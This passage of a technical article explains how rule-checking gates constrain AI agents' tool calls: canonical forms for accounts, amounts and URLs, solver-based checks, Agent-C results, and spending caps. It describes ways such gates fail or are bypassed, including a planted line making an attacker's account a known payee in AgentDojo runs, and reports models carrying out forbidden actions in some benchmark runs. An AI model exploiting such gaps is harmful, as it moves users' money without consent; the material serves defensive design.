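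The third step makes sure the tool acts on the same value the gate checked. Most agents send arguments as JSON, a text format made of named properties and lists. If an agent sends `{"to": "Lena", "to": "Omar"}`, one JSON reader may keep the first value and another the last, so the gate could approve a payment to Lena and the tool could then pay Omar. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman), which defines a single way to write any given JSON data, forbids repeated property names. If the gate also passes its own converted copy to the tool, the tool can't interpret the original differently. For the same reason, the confirmation screen should show the user the converted value.

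Converting a value a second time must not change it, so a conversion c should satisfy c(c(x)) = c(x). Otherwise a value that passes through two components may no longer match a copy that passed through one. If the conversion is wrong, an auditor needs the original value to tell a bad request from a bad conversion.

### Account numbers, addresses and names

For an international bank account number (IBAN), the canonical form has no spaces and only capital letters. Its two check digits allow the conversion to reject most typing errors. An account number should stay a string even if it consists only of digits, because converting it to a number removes leading zeros and can change long values. Many JSON readers store numbers in 64-bit binary floating point, which represents every whole number only up to about 9 quadrillion. In that format 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become the same number,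 so a confirmation for one account would cover the other.

Researchers have published little on how often agents rewrite a value between one call and the next. The nearest evidence comes from the AgentDojo banking runs. The script by Kekatos and colleagues accepted a payee as known only if the account number appeared in capitals and digits without spaces, so a supplier whose number had spaces in the records would have stayed unknown. This strictness also gave some accidental protection. When they planted a line with the attacker's account number in 403 runs that their rule had flagged, the attacker became a known payee in 94% of the runs if the number was in the expected format, and in none if it was reformatted. Converting account numbers to a canonical form before comparing them would probably have removed this protection. The better defence, which they also tested, is to accept account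 numbers only from replies to lookups that the agent itself made.

Letter case never matters in the domain of an e-mail address, so the conversion can put the domain in lower case. Whether case matters before the @ sign depends on the receiving server. The Unicode Consortium notes that programs cannot query a server to find out whether it treats mark@ and Mark@ as the same mailbox, and that some programs keep lists of providers known to ignore case or dots. Without such a list, a permission gate should leave the part before the @ sign unchanged.

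Text outside the English alphabet can have several encodings that look identical. The é in René can be one character, or an e followed by a separate accent. Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines conversions that remove such differences, after which a program can compare the stored bytes. Two of them matter here:

- NFC merges only encodings of the same character, such as the two forms of é.
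- NFKC also merges variants that may look different, such as a superscript ⁹ and an ordinary 9.

The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, especially where security is a concern. But NFKC loses information. For example, it turns 10⁹ into 109, which is harmless in a user name but serious in a payment instruction. Normalization should run on the finished string, because joining two normalized strings can produce one that is not normalized. Later versions of Unicode leave normalized text unchanged if its characters were already assigned, so a stored confirmation stays valid after a software update.

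Neither conversion merges look-alikes from different alphabets. "Paypal" written with two Cyrillic letters а is a different string from the Latin "paypal", and a payment rule should treat it as different. To detect such pairs, the Unicode Consortium maps each string to a "skeleton" in which look-alikes share one symbol. Using skeletons as canonical forms would let a confirmation for the real company also cover its imitator. But the gate can use them to detect a new recipient with the same skeleton as a known one but a different canonical form, then stop the payment and alert the user. Skeletons can change between Unicode versions, so stored ones need recomputing after an update.

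Even a normalized name is a poor value for x. Two contacts can both be called Lena, and somebody may edit Lena's contact entry between the confirmation and the payment. The application should look up the account before it asks the user to confirm, show the name and account, and record the account in both the confirmation and payment events. If Lena has two accounts, they are different values, because the user confirmed only one.

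A rule can also fail by comparing different kinds of identifier. One example rule from AWS allows a balance query only after two completed transfers to that customer. It compares the transfer's `toAccount` with the query's `customerId`, but the balance tool returns account number and customer number as separate fields. If a customer's two numbers differ, the transfer count stays at zero and the engine denies every balance query for that customer.

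### Amounts, currencies and times

The values 50 and 50.00 differ as text. The scheme by Rundgren and colleagues rewrites the JSON number 4.50 as 4.5, and so 50.00 as 50, but leaves the string "50.00" unchanged. They still advise sending money as strings, because binary floating point cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, not 0.3. Floating point also has a value called NaN ("not a number") that does not equal itself, and the scheme requires software to stop with an error when it encounters NaN.

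A whole number of cents is a good canonical form for euro amounts, but the conversion should work directly on the decimal text. A program that reads 19.99 as a floating-point number and multiplies it by 100 gets 1998.9999999999998, and dropping the fraction makes the payment a cent short. Some inputs are ambiguous. "1.200" means twelve hundred in Germany and one and a fifth in Britain, so the gate should reject it unless the application fixes the notation for that field.

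The tools in the AWS examples take amounts as integers. This avoids rounding but doesn't specify the unit. If the confirmation is in euros and the tool uses cents, the number 120 matches and Lena receives 1.20 euros instead of 120. An agent that pays in several currencies needs the currency code as part of the value, so that a confirmation of 300 euros doesn't match a payment of 300 dollars. Converting at the day's exchange rate is no substitute, because the rate may change between the confirmation and the payment, and a match would then depend on when the agent pays.

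For a moment in time, the canonical form is a UTC timestamp with a fixed number of decimals, so 09:30 in Berlin in summer and 07:30 UTC become the same value. A local time without a zone can be ambiguous. For example, 02:30 occurs twice in Berlin on 25 October 2026 because the clocks go back. Calendar dates should not go through this conversion. Midnight on 9 October in Berlin is still 8 October in UTC, so a payment scheduled for the ninth would move to the eighth.

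### URLs and file paths

The internet standard for web addresses, reproduced in SuikaWiki's *RFC 3986//6*, states that comparison can never find every pair of addresses that lead to the same resource, since an owner can serve one page from two domains. Its methods therefore avoid ever treating different resources as equal, but miss some equal ones. This suits a rule that permits access to confirmed addresses, but a rule that forbids certain addresses will fail to block any equivalent address that the comparison misses. A list of allowed addresses is therefore safer than a list of blocked ones.

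In the canonical form, the scheme (such as `https`) and the host name are in lower case and the default port number is removed, but the path keeps its letter case. Masinter's draft standard for addresses with international characters also requires software to turn a relative address such as `../invoice` into a full one before comparing it, and to ignore the part after `#` when comparing addresses to decide whether to fetch a page. If an address is used only as a name and never fetched, the draft prescribes plain string comparison.

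File paths also need to be converted before they are compared. The path `/work/reports/../../etc/passwd` starts with `/work/reports` but leads to `/etc/passwd`. The conversion has to resolve the `..` segments and any symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. Whether `Report.txt` and `report.txt` are one file depends on the file system. Another program may change a link after the check, so it is safest for the gate to open the file and give the tool the open file rather than its path.

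### Missing, default and nested arguments

An agent can leave out an optional argument, such as the start and end dates in AWS's transaction-history tool. If a payment tool defaults to euros, a call without a currency and a call with "EUR" do the same thing and should have the same canonical form. JSON has no default values, so the scheme by Rundgren and colleagues does not fill them in. The gate must take the defaults from the tool's definition. If a default depends on the moment, such as "today", the gate should work out the value once and pass it on.

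A missing value must never act as a wildcard. If a confirmation without an amount matched every payment, the agent could choose the amount. Matching would also no longer be transitive, since 120 would match "missing" and "missing" would match 900, but 120 would not match 900. When a required value is absent and the tool has no default, the gate should refuse the call.

Kekatos and colleagues recommend that an approval cover the exact payee and amount instead of payments in general. Other arguments may matter too. If the tool has an option for urgent transfers that costs 15 euros, and the rule compares only x and y, the agent can switch that option on without the user's consent. The rule's author has to decide, for each of the tool's arguments, whether its value must match what the user confirmed.

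Some arguments are whole structures. Suppose the user confirms a batch with two payments:

`[{"to": "Lena", "cents": 12000}, {"to": "Omar", "cents": 30000}]`

Rundgren and colleagues sort the property names at every level, so the order of "to" and "cents" makes no difference. They keep the order of lists, because JSON cannot express whether that order matters. It matters for a list of commands but not for this batch, so the gate can convert each payment to canonical text and then sort the payments by that text. It should keep duplicates, because two payments of 120 euros to Lena are not the same as one.

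If a tool takes recipients and amounts as two parallel lists, sorting each list separately can make different payments look the same. Suppose the user confirms [Lena, Omar] with [120, 300], and the agent requests [Omar, Lena] with [120, 300]. The two calls look identical after the gate sorts the lists, although the agent's call would send Lena the 300 euros meant for Omar. The conversion has to pair each recipient with their amount before sorting.

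Each field needs its own conversion before the JSON step, because that step does not change the contents of strings. It does not apply Unicode normalization, and it treats "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" and "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z" as different strings. Once every field is in canonical form, the batch has one fixed text. A rule can then check that the user confirmed exactly this batch by using that text, or a cryptographic hash of it, as the single value b in `pay_batch(b) → once[0,60] confirm_batch(b)`. For a spending cap, the log should also record each payment in the batch as a separate event, because a hash contains no amounts to add up.

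## Comparing arguments by arithmetic, string and other functions

Canonical forms let a gate check whether two values are equal, but many rules compare values that may differ. A refund may be smaller than the original charge but never larger. An agent may open any page under a domain that the user has approved, or buy at any price within 5% of the quote.

Such rules need interpreted functions and relations, which are those with a fixed meaning. Whether charge(17, 8000) holds depends on the trace, but 5000 ≤ 8000 is true in every trace. Addition, "is a prefix of" and the function that takes the host name from a web address are interpreted too. With amounts in cents, the three rules are:

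```
always ∀o ∀r (refund(o, r) → ∃a (once charge(o, a) and r ≤ a))
always ∀u (fetch(u) → ∃d (once approve(d) and under(host(u), d)))
always ∀i ∀p (buy(i, p) → ∃q (once quote(i, q) and 100·|p − q| ≤ 5·q))
```

The event charge(o, a) is the payment tool's report that it charged a cents for order o, and refund(o, r) is the agent's request to pay back r cents. The relation under(h, d) holds if host h is domain d or one of its subdomains.

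### The refund rule both ways

Suppose the shop charged 80 euros (8000 cents) for order 17 and the agent requests refund(17, 9000). The gate takes o = 17 and r = 9000 from the request, finds a = 8000 in its records, and refuses because 9000 ≤ 8000 is false. The gate is only testing the relation here, since events have already supplied every value, and the test requires one computation per recorded charge.

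Generating here means finding all pairs (o, r) that satisfy the right side of the rule by itself, before any request arrives. This never finishes, because order 17 alone goes with 8000, 7999, 7998 and so on, down through zero and all the negative numbers. The payment rule avoids the problem because confirm(x, y) holds for only finitely many pairs, which fit in a table.

The list of answers also shows that the rule allows refund(17, −5000). A payment tool that doesn't reject negative amounts might then charge the customer another 50 euros. The condition should be `0 < r and r ≤ a`. Even then, two refunds of 50 euros for the same order would both pass, because stopping the second one requires a sum over events.

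The way a rule is written can needlessly force a monitor to generate values. The formula `once ∃a (charge(o, a) and r ≤ a)` means the same as the right side above, but puts the comparison inside "once". A monitor that evaluates formulas from the inside out would have to evaluate the comparison when the charge occurs, before r has a value. In the version above, "once" covers only the charge, so the monitor stores the pair (17, 8000) and compares 8000 with r when the refund request comes.

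For some relations, matching values are easy to generate in only one direction. The host shop.example.com is under only three domains: itself, example.com and com. A gate can look up these three among the approved domains instead of comparing the host with each approved domain. But listing every host under example.com is impractical. Likewise, a string of n characters has n + 1 prefixes, but infinitely many strings start with it. Addition, by contrast, works in every direction, since any two of the numbers in r + f = a determine the third.

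*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy store the result of one tool call and check later arguments against it with arbitrary Python functions. The rule language can be this rich because the functions run only on actual values. Languages designed for analysis in advance often permit only equality, to keep that analysis decidable. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is told to refund the person who sent money last week, and the recipient and amount must appear in last week's transactions. If two people sent money that week, separate checks for recipient and amount would accept one person's name with the other's amount, the same mistake as with Ana and Ben.

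The airline rule in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. This stops an agent from inventing an amount, but it allows a refund of twice the fare, which also depends on the lookup. The rule still needs r ≤ a to limit the refund.

### When a solver helps

A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. "Modulo theories" means it has built-in methods for interpreted functions, such as arithmetic and string functions. It returns "satisfiable", usually with example values, "unsatisfiable" if no values work, or "unknown" if it stops without deciding. For example, the formula x > 3, y > 1 and x + y = 5 is unsatisfiable over the whole numbers, because x + y must be at least 6.

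For refund(17, 9000), one line of ordinary code can find that 9000 ≤ 8000 is false, so a solver is worth using only when some values are still unknown. Suppose every payment needs a later receipt for the same amount, and another rule forbids receipts above 200 euros. A request to pay 300 euros breaks neither rule yet, but a solver can show that no receipt amount z satisfies both z = 300 and z ≤ 200. The gate can then refuse the payment because it would require an impossible receipt.

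He et al. use both methods. Their agent writes a plan before it calls any tool, so some values, such as how long ago the customer booked, are still unknown. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks the plan for all possible values at once. In one example, it rejects a plan that checks the 24-hour cancellation limit but not whether the customer has already flown. During the run, a gate evaluates the same rules on the actual values without a solver. In 207 tasks with four models, this system had no rule violations, while the best alternative reached 93% conformance.

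A solver can also produce a single example when the full set of answers is infinite. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to search for a short trace that passes a set of generated checks but contradicts a model of how the tools behave. A single such trace shows that the checks are too weak or the model too strict. For formulas that mix temporal operators with unrestricted arithmetic, whether a satisfying example exists is undecidable in general, so a solver must sometimes answer "unknown".

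### Agent-C and the meaning of perfect conformance

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which runs the SMT solver Z3 on each proposed tool call. Its rules combine five temporal forms (Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists) with comparisons, addition, multiplication, string length, joining strings, and "contains". The refund rule would read:

```
Before(refund(order=o, amount=r), True,
       charge(order=p, amount=a), p == o && r <= a)
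```

Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and has Z3 search for a continuation that obeys all the rules. It discards the call if Z3 finds none or times out after two minutes. The search matters for "After" rules such as the one about receipts. For the refund rule, no continuation can change the result, so evaluating the rule directly would be enough.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Its conformance, the share of runs that broke none of the written rules, was 100% in every setting.

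| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

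A run counts as a success only if the agent finishes the task and obeys the rules, so an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it finished by breaking a rule. Part of the improvement, especially for the weaker model, may come from this definition. The success rates in the abstract of Kamath and colleagues' conference version are lower, but the gains are similar, at about three percentage points for each of the two commercial models.

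In 17 retail tasks where the user tried to obtain something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful action in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds for an ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without. The difference includes the time for generating new calls after refusals, so it doesn't measure Z3's running time alone.

A gate that enforces a set of rules should score 100% when the score counts violations of those same rules. That score confirms that the software works, but not that the rules express the policy. For example, the formula that lets refunds go to the customer's existing gift card is `contains(payment, "gift_card")`, which is true of any identifier containing that text, including one for someone else's gift card. Unless the refund tool catches this, a run can send money to the wrong person and still count as fully conformant.

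Rules that require the user's confirmation have a similar gap. τ-bench has no event for the user's consent, so the researchers added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent itself must call before it changes data. As with Dogwood's ApproveSale tool, the rule can be satisfied even if the user never said yes.

The proof of Agent-C's formal guarantee covers only sessions that end normally. If the agent stops while an "After" rule is still unfulfilled, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

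### Letting a language model fill in the values

Agent-C takes its values from recorded arguments and outputs and from functions that read the tools' databases. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) have GPT-4o extract these values from the conversation and the proposed call. They write the policy in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, and an expert lists the values the check needs for each tool. Z3 then tries to satisfy the policy by assigning values to any remaining unknowns. If it succeeds, the call goes ahead. If not, the agent sees which conditions clashed and can revise its plan up to three times.

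The test used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with four runs each and GPT-4.1 as the agent. The check reduced the share of data-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Task success was slightly higher and more consistent with the check. The chance that all attempts at a task succeed fell by 26% between one attempt and four, compared with 40% without the check. Winston and colleagues do not report how long the checks took, though each one calls both GPT-4o and the solver.

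They do not break down the remaining invalid calls, some of which may have broken no policy at all. But the design has two weak points that could explain part of them. GPT-4o can extract a wrong value, in which case Z3 reasons correctly about false information. The rules can also be too weak. An AWS tool translated the airline policy into about 600 lines, which a language model rated about 95% complete. One of the rules amounted to

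`booked_within_24h → cancellation_allowed`.

For a booking made 30 hours ago, the left side is false, so the formula holds regardless of the right side. Z3 can set `cancellation_allowed` to true and return "satisfiable", and the gate lets the cancellation through. The rule also needs the reverse implication, that the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within 24 hours or another listed reason applies. The researchers found such gaps by running the benchmark and corrected them by hand.

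Missing values cause the same trouble. If the extraction finds no original charge for a refund of 90 euros (r = 9000), a is another unknown, and Z3 can set a = 9000 to satisfy r ≤ a. For a permission, it is safer to search for values that break the rule and allow the call only if the solver proves that none exist. When a is unknown, the solver finds a violation at a = 0, and the gate blocks the refund. When a = 8000 and r = 5000, the refund passes because both values are fixed and satisfy the rule.

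### Leaving a limit open

People who write rules often know a rule's form before they know the right number to put in it. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019) presents SyMon, a monitor for rules with unknown time limits and data values. It returns a constraint describing all the values for which the log matches the rule, rather than a yes or no. In one example, a system should copy each change of a variable to variable b within a certain time. On a short log, SyMon reports a violation for variable c if the limit is at most 2 time units, and for variable a if it is at most 1.

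The payment rule can have such unknowns too. Suppose a payment needs a confirmation for the same recipient from the past w minutes, and may exceed the confirmed amount by up to s euros. On the morning's trace with the two later payments at 10:05, these limits lead to a violation:

| Recipient | Limits that lead to a violation |
|---|---|
| Omar | s < 50, or w < 55 |
| Lena | w < 35, or w < 65 together with s < 40 |

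Lena's second case comes from her last payment of 120 euros. Her confirmation for that amount is 65 minutes old, but one for 80 euros is 35 minutes old and covers the payment if s is at least 40. With s = 50 and w = 55, the whole trace passes, including the 350-euro payment to Omar that the user never approved. An author who chooses limits to fit old logs should first remove the known violations, or the new rule will permit them.

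SyMon handles infinitely many candidates by storing the possible numbers as regions bounded by linear inequalities. For an unknown string, it stores either one value or a finite list of excluded values. Each event narrows these sets. In the three tests, running time grew in proportion to the length of the log, and memory use stayed nearly constant. One test was to find users and periods where the user withdrew more than half of the total amount. SyMon processed 2,000 events in 14 seconds, while a general-purpose model checker ran out of memory. Ordinary monitors are much faster on simpler rules. DejaVu has processed 1.1 million events in about 30 seconds. Symbolic monitoring is therefore better suited to choosing limits from old logs, and a plain gate can then enforce those limits.

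### Practical traps

Overflow can make a correct formula give the wrong result. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. If a quote is 500,000 euros and the price is 714,748.37 euros, both stored in cents, then 100·|p − q| in the 5% rule is 2,147,483,700. This wraps round to a negative number, so the gate accepts a price 43% above the quote. A solver that uses mathematical integers would not detect this error. *Schwarz* (2026), on program verification with language models, recommends ordinary integer arithmetic for most proofs and fixed-width integers only where wraparound or truncation affects the result. In a gate, it is simplest to use integers of unlimited size or reject amounts above a fixed maximum.

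Rounding can change the result at the limit. Five percent of 19.99 euros is 99.95 cents. A program that rounds this to 100 cents accepts a price of 20.99 euros, but the rule as written rejects it, because 100 · 100 is more than 5 · 1999. Multiplying both sides by 100 avoids the fraction.

The multiplied version also avoids division by zero. The condition |p − q| / q ≤ 0.05 is undefined for a free item (q = 0). Some programming languages stop with an error here, and the gate must then refuse the call instead of skipping the check. In SMT-LIB, the result of dividing by zero can be any number, so a solver can pick one below 0.05 and accept any price. In the multiplied version, only p = 0 passes when q = 0.

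A function can also lack an input because a condition reads an argument that the tool does not accept. Such a condition would block the tool permanently. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, found nine of these cases in its airline and retail rules. Comparing the names in the rules with the tool definitions finds these errors in milliseconds, without a solver.

In many programming languages, a regular expression search can match part of a string, so `example\.com` matches `example.com.attacker.net`. Requiring the match to be at the end of the string still lets `notexample.com` through. The relation under(h, d) should therefore hold only if h equals d or ends with a dot followed by d, and the gate should apply it to the host name, not to the full address. In SMT-LIB, a regular expression must match the whole string, so the same pattern can be safe in the solver and unsafe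 in the gate's code.

Finally, some functions return different results at different times. The refund comparison could move out of "once" only because r ≤ a never changes. If the charge was in dollars and the refund is in euros, the comparison depends on the exchange rate. Inside "once", it uses the rate on the day of the charge, and outside, the rate on the day of the refund. The rule's author should choose one and record that rate in the trace, so that an auditor who repeats the check gets the same result. The same applies if the rule puts a yes-or-no question to a language model, as Tiffany and colleagues allow, because the model's output may differ the second time.

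Recording is not enough when the tool's own data can change before the call runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data that their rules read. In a real shop, the warehouse may ship an order after the gate has found it "pending" but before the agent cancels it. To prevent this, the cancellation tool must check the status again in the same database transaction as the cancellation.

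## Spending caps and rate limits

Several small payments can together exceed a spending cap, just as two refunds of 50 euros can exceed a charge of 80. To catch either violation, a rule needs aggregation, which computes a count, sum, minimum, maximum or average over the bindings that satisfy a formula. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015) added aggregation to MFOTL in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, modelling it on SQL, the standard language for database queries.

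### Adding up bindings

With slightly simplified symbols, an aggregation formula looks like this:

`[SUM y (x, y, t). A](s; g)`

- `A` is a formula that selects the events to add up.
- `y`, directly after SUM, is the variable whose values go into the sum.
- `(x, y, t)` lists the variables of A that don't appear in the result.
- `s` is the result.
- `g` stands for the grouping variables. Each combination of their values has its own sum, and without any there is one overall sum.

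For fixed values of the grouping variables, the formula holds if s equals the sum of y over all bindings of x, y and t that make A true at the current time point. Each binding contributes its value of y, even if another binding has the same value. Replacing SUM with CNT, MIN, MAX or AVG gives the other aggregations.

An example from Basin and colleagues has four rows: (1, b, a), (2, b, a), (1, c, a) and (4, c, b). Summing the first column and grouping by the third gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for group a and 4 for group b. The number 1 counts twice in group a because it comes from two bindings, (1, b) and (1, c).

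### Why the time point has to be a variable

An agent pays Omar 2,000 euros three times within an hour, and the rule's author has written the sum as

`[SUM y (x, y). once[0,60] pay(x, y)](s)`.

The formula `once[0,60] pay(x, y)` is true for x = Omar and y = 2000, however often the agent made that payment. There is only one binding, so the sum is 2,000, and it would still be 2,000 after a hundred payments. To keep the payments apart, the formula needs the predicate tp(t), which holds when t is the number of the current time point:

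`[SUM y (x, y, t). once[0,60] (pay(x, y) and tp(t))](s)`.

| Time point | Event | Binding without t | Binding with t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pay(Omar, 2000) | (Omar, 2000) | (Omar, 2000, 0) |
| 1 | pay(Omar, 2000) | the same one | (Omar, 2000, 1) |
| 2 | pay(Omar, 2000) | the same one | (Omar, 2000, 2) |
| | **Sum** | **2,000** | **6,000** |

The parentheses matter because in `(once[0,60] pay(x, y)) and tp(t)`, t is the number of the current time point for every payment, so the three bindings merge again.

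Basin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with withdrawals of 9, 3 and 3 by the same user, which add up to 12 instead of 15 because the two 3s are counted once. Most of their rules separate equal withdrawals by clock time, but if the clock counts whole days, two equal withdrawals by one user on the same day still merge.

SQL keeps duplicate rows unless the query contains DISTINCT, so an author with database experience will expect 6,000 from either formula. It is hard to make logic behave the same way, especially with negation. For example, a payment that is both urgent and foreign could count once or twice under `urgent(x, y) or foreign(x, y)`, and, depending on the choice, some standard laws of logic stop holding.

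Time points fail in two situations, and both call for a request identifier. In some logs one time point holds several events, and then two identical payments at the same time point merge despite t. The opposite error comes from logging systems that resend events. Hallé (2017), in *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing*, describes "at least once" delivery, which guarantees that an event arrives but may deliver it twice. One payment then occupies two time points and counts double. If every request has its own identifier r, the formula

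`[SUM y (r, x, y). once[0,60] pay(r, x, y)](s)`

is correct in both situations. The software around the agent must create r. If the agent could choose it, two payments with the same recipient, amount and identifier would count as one. AWS's event schema contains a request identifier, but AWS leaves it out of the list of fields that a condition can use.

### Caps per account, per recipient and per order

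For a trace that contains the payments of one account, the spending cap of 500 euros in 24 hours is

`always ∀s ([SUM y (x, y, t). once[0,1439] (pay(x, y) and tp(t))](s) → s ≤ 500)`.

The interval covers 1,440 whole minutes including the present one, so a payment made in the same minute yesterday no longer counts. Moving x behind the semicolon turns this into a cap for each recipient:

`always ∀x ∀s ([SUM y (y, t). once[0,1439] (pay(x, y) and tp(t))](s; x) → s ≤ 500)`.

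On the morning's trace the sums develop as follows.

| Time point | Event | Account | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | confirm(Lena, 120) | 0 | no result | no result |
| 1 | pay(Lena, 120) | 120 | 120 | no result |
| 3 | pay(Omar, 350) | 470 | 120 | 350 |
| 5 | pay(Lena, 80) | **550** | 200 | 350 |

Only the account's cap is broken. A cap per recipient is weak on its own, because an agent that can pay ten new recipients can spend 5,000 euros. If one log mixes several accounts, the payment event needs the account as an extra argument c:

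`always ∀c ∀s ([SUM y (x, y, t). once[0,1439] (pay(c, x, y) and tp(t))](s; c) → s ≤ 500)`.

Written policies often omit the grouping variable. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* points out that "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three per caller or three per account.

The table also covers empty groups. The sum over no payments is 0 when there are no grouping variables, but when there are, a group with no payments has no result. If its result were 0, the formula would be true for every name that never occurred in the trace, and the monitor could not list them.

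For a maximum this makes no difference, because a recipient without payments can't exceed a cap. A minimum is different. Here is a rule that a payment needs at least two approvals:

`always ∀x ∀y ∀n ((pay(x, y) and [CNT t (t). once (approve(x, y) and tp(t))](n; x, y)) → n ≥ 2)`.

With one approval the gate refuses the payment. With none, no value of n makes the left side true, so the implication holds and the payment passes. The count has to be on the right:

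`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → ∃n ([CNT t (t). once (approve(x, y) and tp(t))](n; x, y) and n ≥ 2))`.

The same pattern expresses the single-use approval that compares the number of payments with the number of confirmations. It also limits the total refund for an order:

A first-order temporal rule can cap the total refunded on an order at the amount charged for it: `always ∀o ∀r (refund(o, r) → ∃s ∃a ([SUM q (q, t). once (refund(o, q) and tp(t))](s; o) and once charge(o, a) and s ≤ a))`. Whenever an agent refunds order `o`, the sum `s` of all refunds on that order so far, including the current one, must not exceed the amount `a` of a charge on the same order. Including the time point `t` in the aggregation ensures that equal refunds made at different time points are counted separately.

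Suppose order 17 has a charge of 8,000 cents. The gate allows a refund of 5,000 cents but refuses a second one of the same amount, because it would bring the total refunded, s, to 10,000. If the shop charges some orders in instalments, the amount charged, a, must also be a sum, taken over all the order's charges.

Caps can also depend on data. Basin and colleagues let each user set a limit and find the latest one with "since". For a single account, the formula is

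`always ∀s ∀m (([SUM y (x, y, t). once[0,1439] (pay(x, y) and tp(t))](s) and ((not ∃k limit(k)) since limit(m))) → s ≤ m)`.

An account whose owner never set a limit has no m and therefore no cap. Basin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every new account starts with a default limit. The agent itself must not be able to produce the event limit(m).

### AWS's budget rule step by step

AWS documents a rule that forbids a transfer once the transfers of the past five minutes reach 3,000. In MFOTL notation, the condition for refusing is

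`∃s ([SUM y (y, t). once[0,5] (transfer(y) and tp(t))](s) and s ≥ 3000)`.

The sum includes the current request. With transfers of 1,000 in quick succession, this matters from the third one on.

| Request | Sum with the current request | Decision | Sum without it | Decision on that basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | allow | 0 | allow |
| 2 | 2,000 | allow | 1,000 | allow |
| 3 | 3,000 | **refuse** | 2,000 | allow |
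| 4 | 3,000 | refuse | 3,000 | refuse |

If the sum leaves out the current request, the rule can allow a transfer of any size. The sum before the first request is 0, so a single transfer of a million would pass. Including the current request also means that the sum in this rule never covers an empty set.

Because the condition is s ≥ 3000, the agent can never spend exactly 3,000. In another example, AWS blocks transfers if the 12-hour total would exceed 50,000 dollars, so a total of exactly 50,000 is allowed.

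AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a third cap, which is meant to limit a banking agent to trades worth 60,000 dollars per session. But the printed rule adds up the `cost` argument of market price lookups instead of trades, so trading doesn't change the total. The lookup tool's description doesn't mention a cost. If the lookups have no such argument, the sum is empty. In MFOTL an empty sum without grouping is 0, so the cap would never block a trade.

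The rule is also a permit, so it doesn't override the tutorial's four other permits for the same trading tool. A trade over the limit could still go through because the agent had fetched a price in the past 30 seconds. A cap should be a forbid rule, like the budget rule above. Testing one trace that exceeds the cap would have exposed both mistakes.

Rate limits have the same form as spending caps, with a count in place of the sum. AWS's example forbids a transfer if n > 3, where n is the number of requests in the past five minutes, so the fourth request fails.

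### Requests, responses and refused calls

A spending cap can apply to the total of the payments the agent requested or of those the tool completed. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once, under a cap of 5,000 dollars.

| Transfer | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | allow | 2,000 | allow |
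| B | 0 | allow | 4,000 | allow |
| C | 0 | allow | 6,000 | **refuse** |

If the rule sums the amounts in responses, 6,000 dollars leave the account. A rule that compares only this sum with the cap fails even without parallel calls. After two completed transfers the sum is 4,000, and the rule allows another transfer of 2,000 because that transfer has no response yet and isn't counted. Adding the current amount to the sum fixes the sequential case but not the parallel one.

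Summing requests is safe only if the gate decides on one request at a time. With 3,000 already spent, two copies of the gate could each read 3,000, add 2,000 and allow the transfer, bringing the total to 7,000. The gate must read the total, compare it and record the new request in one indivisible step. AWS prevents this race within a session by permitting only one authorization request at a time.

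The disadvantage is that the sum includes payments that fail. A rule author may want to subtract the amounts of all error events, but in Dogwood the engine also records an error when it refuses a call. An agent that has spent 4,000 could then request another 4,000, receive a refusal, and have a total of 4,000 − 4,000 = 0. The correction has to match each failure with its own request:

`[SUM y (r, x, y). (once[0,1439] pay(r, x, y)) and not once failed(r)](s)`.

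Here failed(r) is a report from the payment tool that no money moved for request r. A timeout does not count, since the payment may have gone through.

Whether refused calls count toward the limit is a separate choice. For example, an agent under AWS's budget rule transfers 1,000 at 12:00 and again at 12:01, and the gate refuses its request for another 1,000 at 12:02.

| New request for 1,000 | Refused calls don't count | Refused calls count |
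|---|---|---|
| 12:05:30 | 2,000, allow | 3,000, refuse |
| 12:06:30, if the gate refused at 12:05:30 | | 3,000, refuse |

If refused calls count toward a limit, each retry extends the block, and an agent that keeps trying may never get through. This suits a rate limit meant to stop guessing or probing. A spending cap should exclude refused calls because they cost nothing.

AWS's own descriptions differ on whether a refused call counts toward a cap. According to the guide to AWS's temporal policies, a refused call becomes an error event, so it doesn't count in a sum over requests. But according to AWS's article on writing policies in natural language, every attempt is a request, and a refused refund still counts against the limit. A short test can settle this by exceeding a small cap once, waiting until the earlier payments have dropped out of the window but the refused request has not, and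 then sending a payment that passes only if the refused one doesn't count.

### Sliding windows and calendar days

Hallé distinguishes a sliding window, which moves forward with the events, from a hopping or tumbling window, which moves by its own width so that windows don't overlap. The cap formulas above use a 24-hour sliding window. A calendar day is close to a tumbling window.

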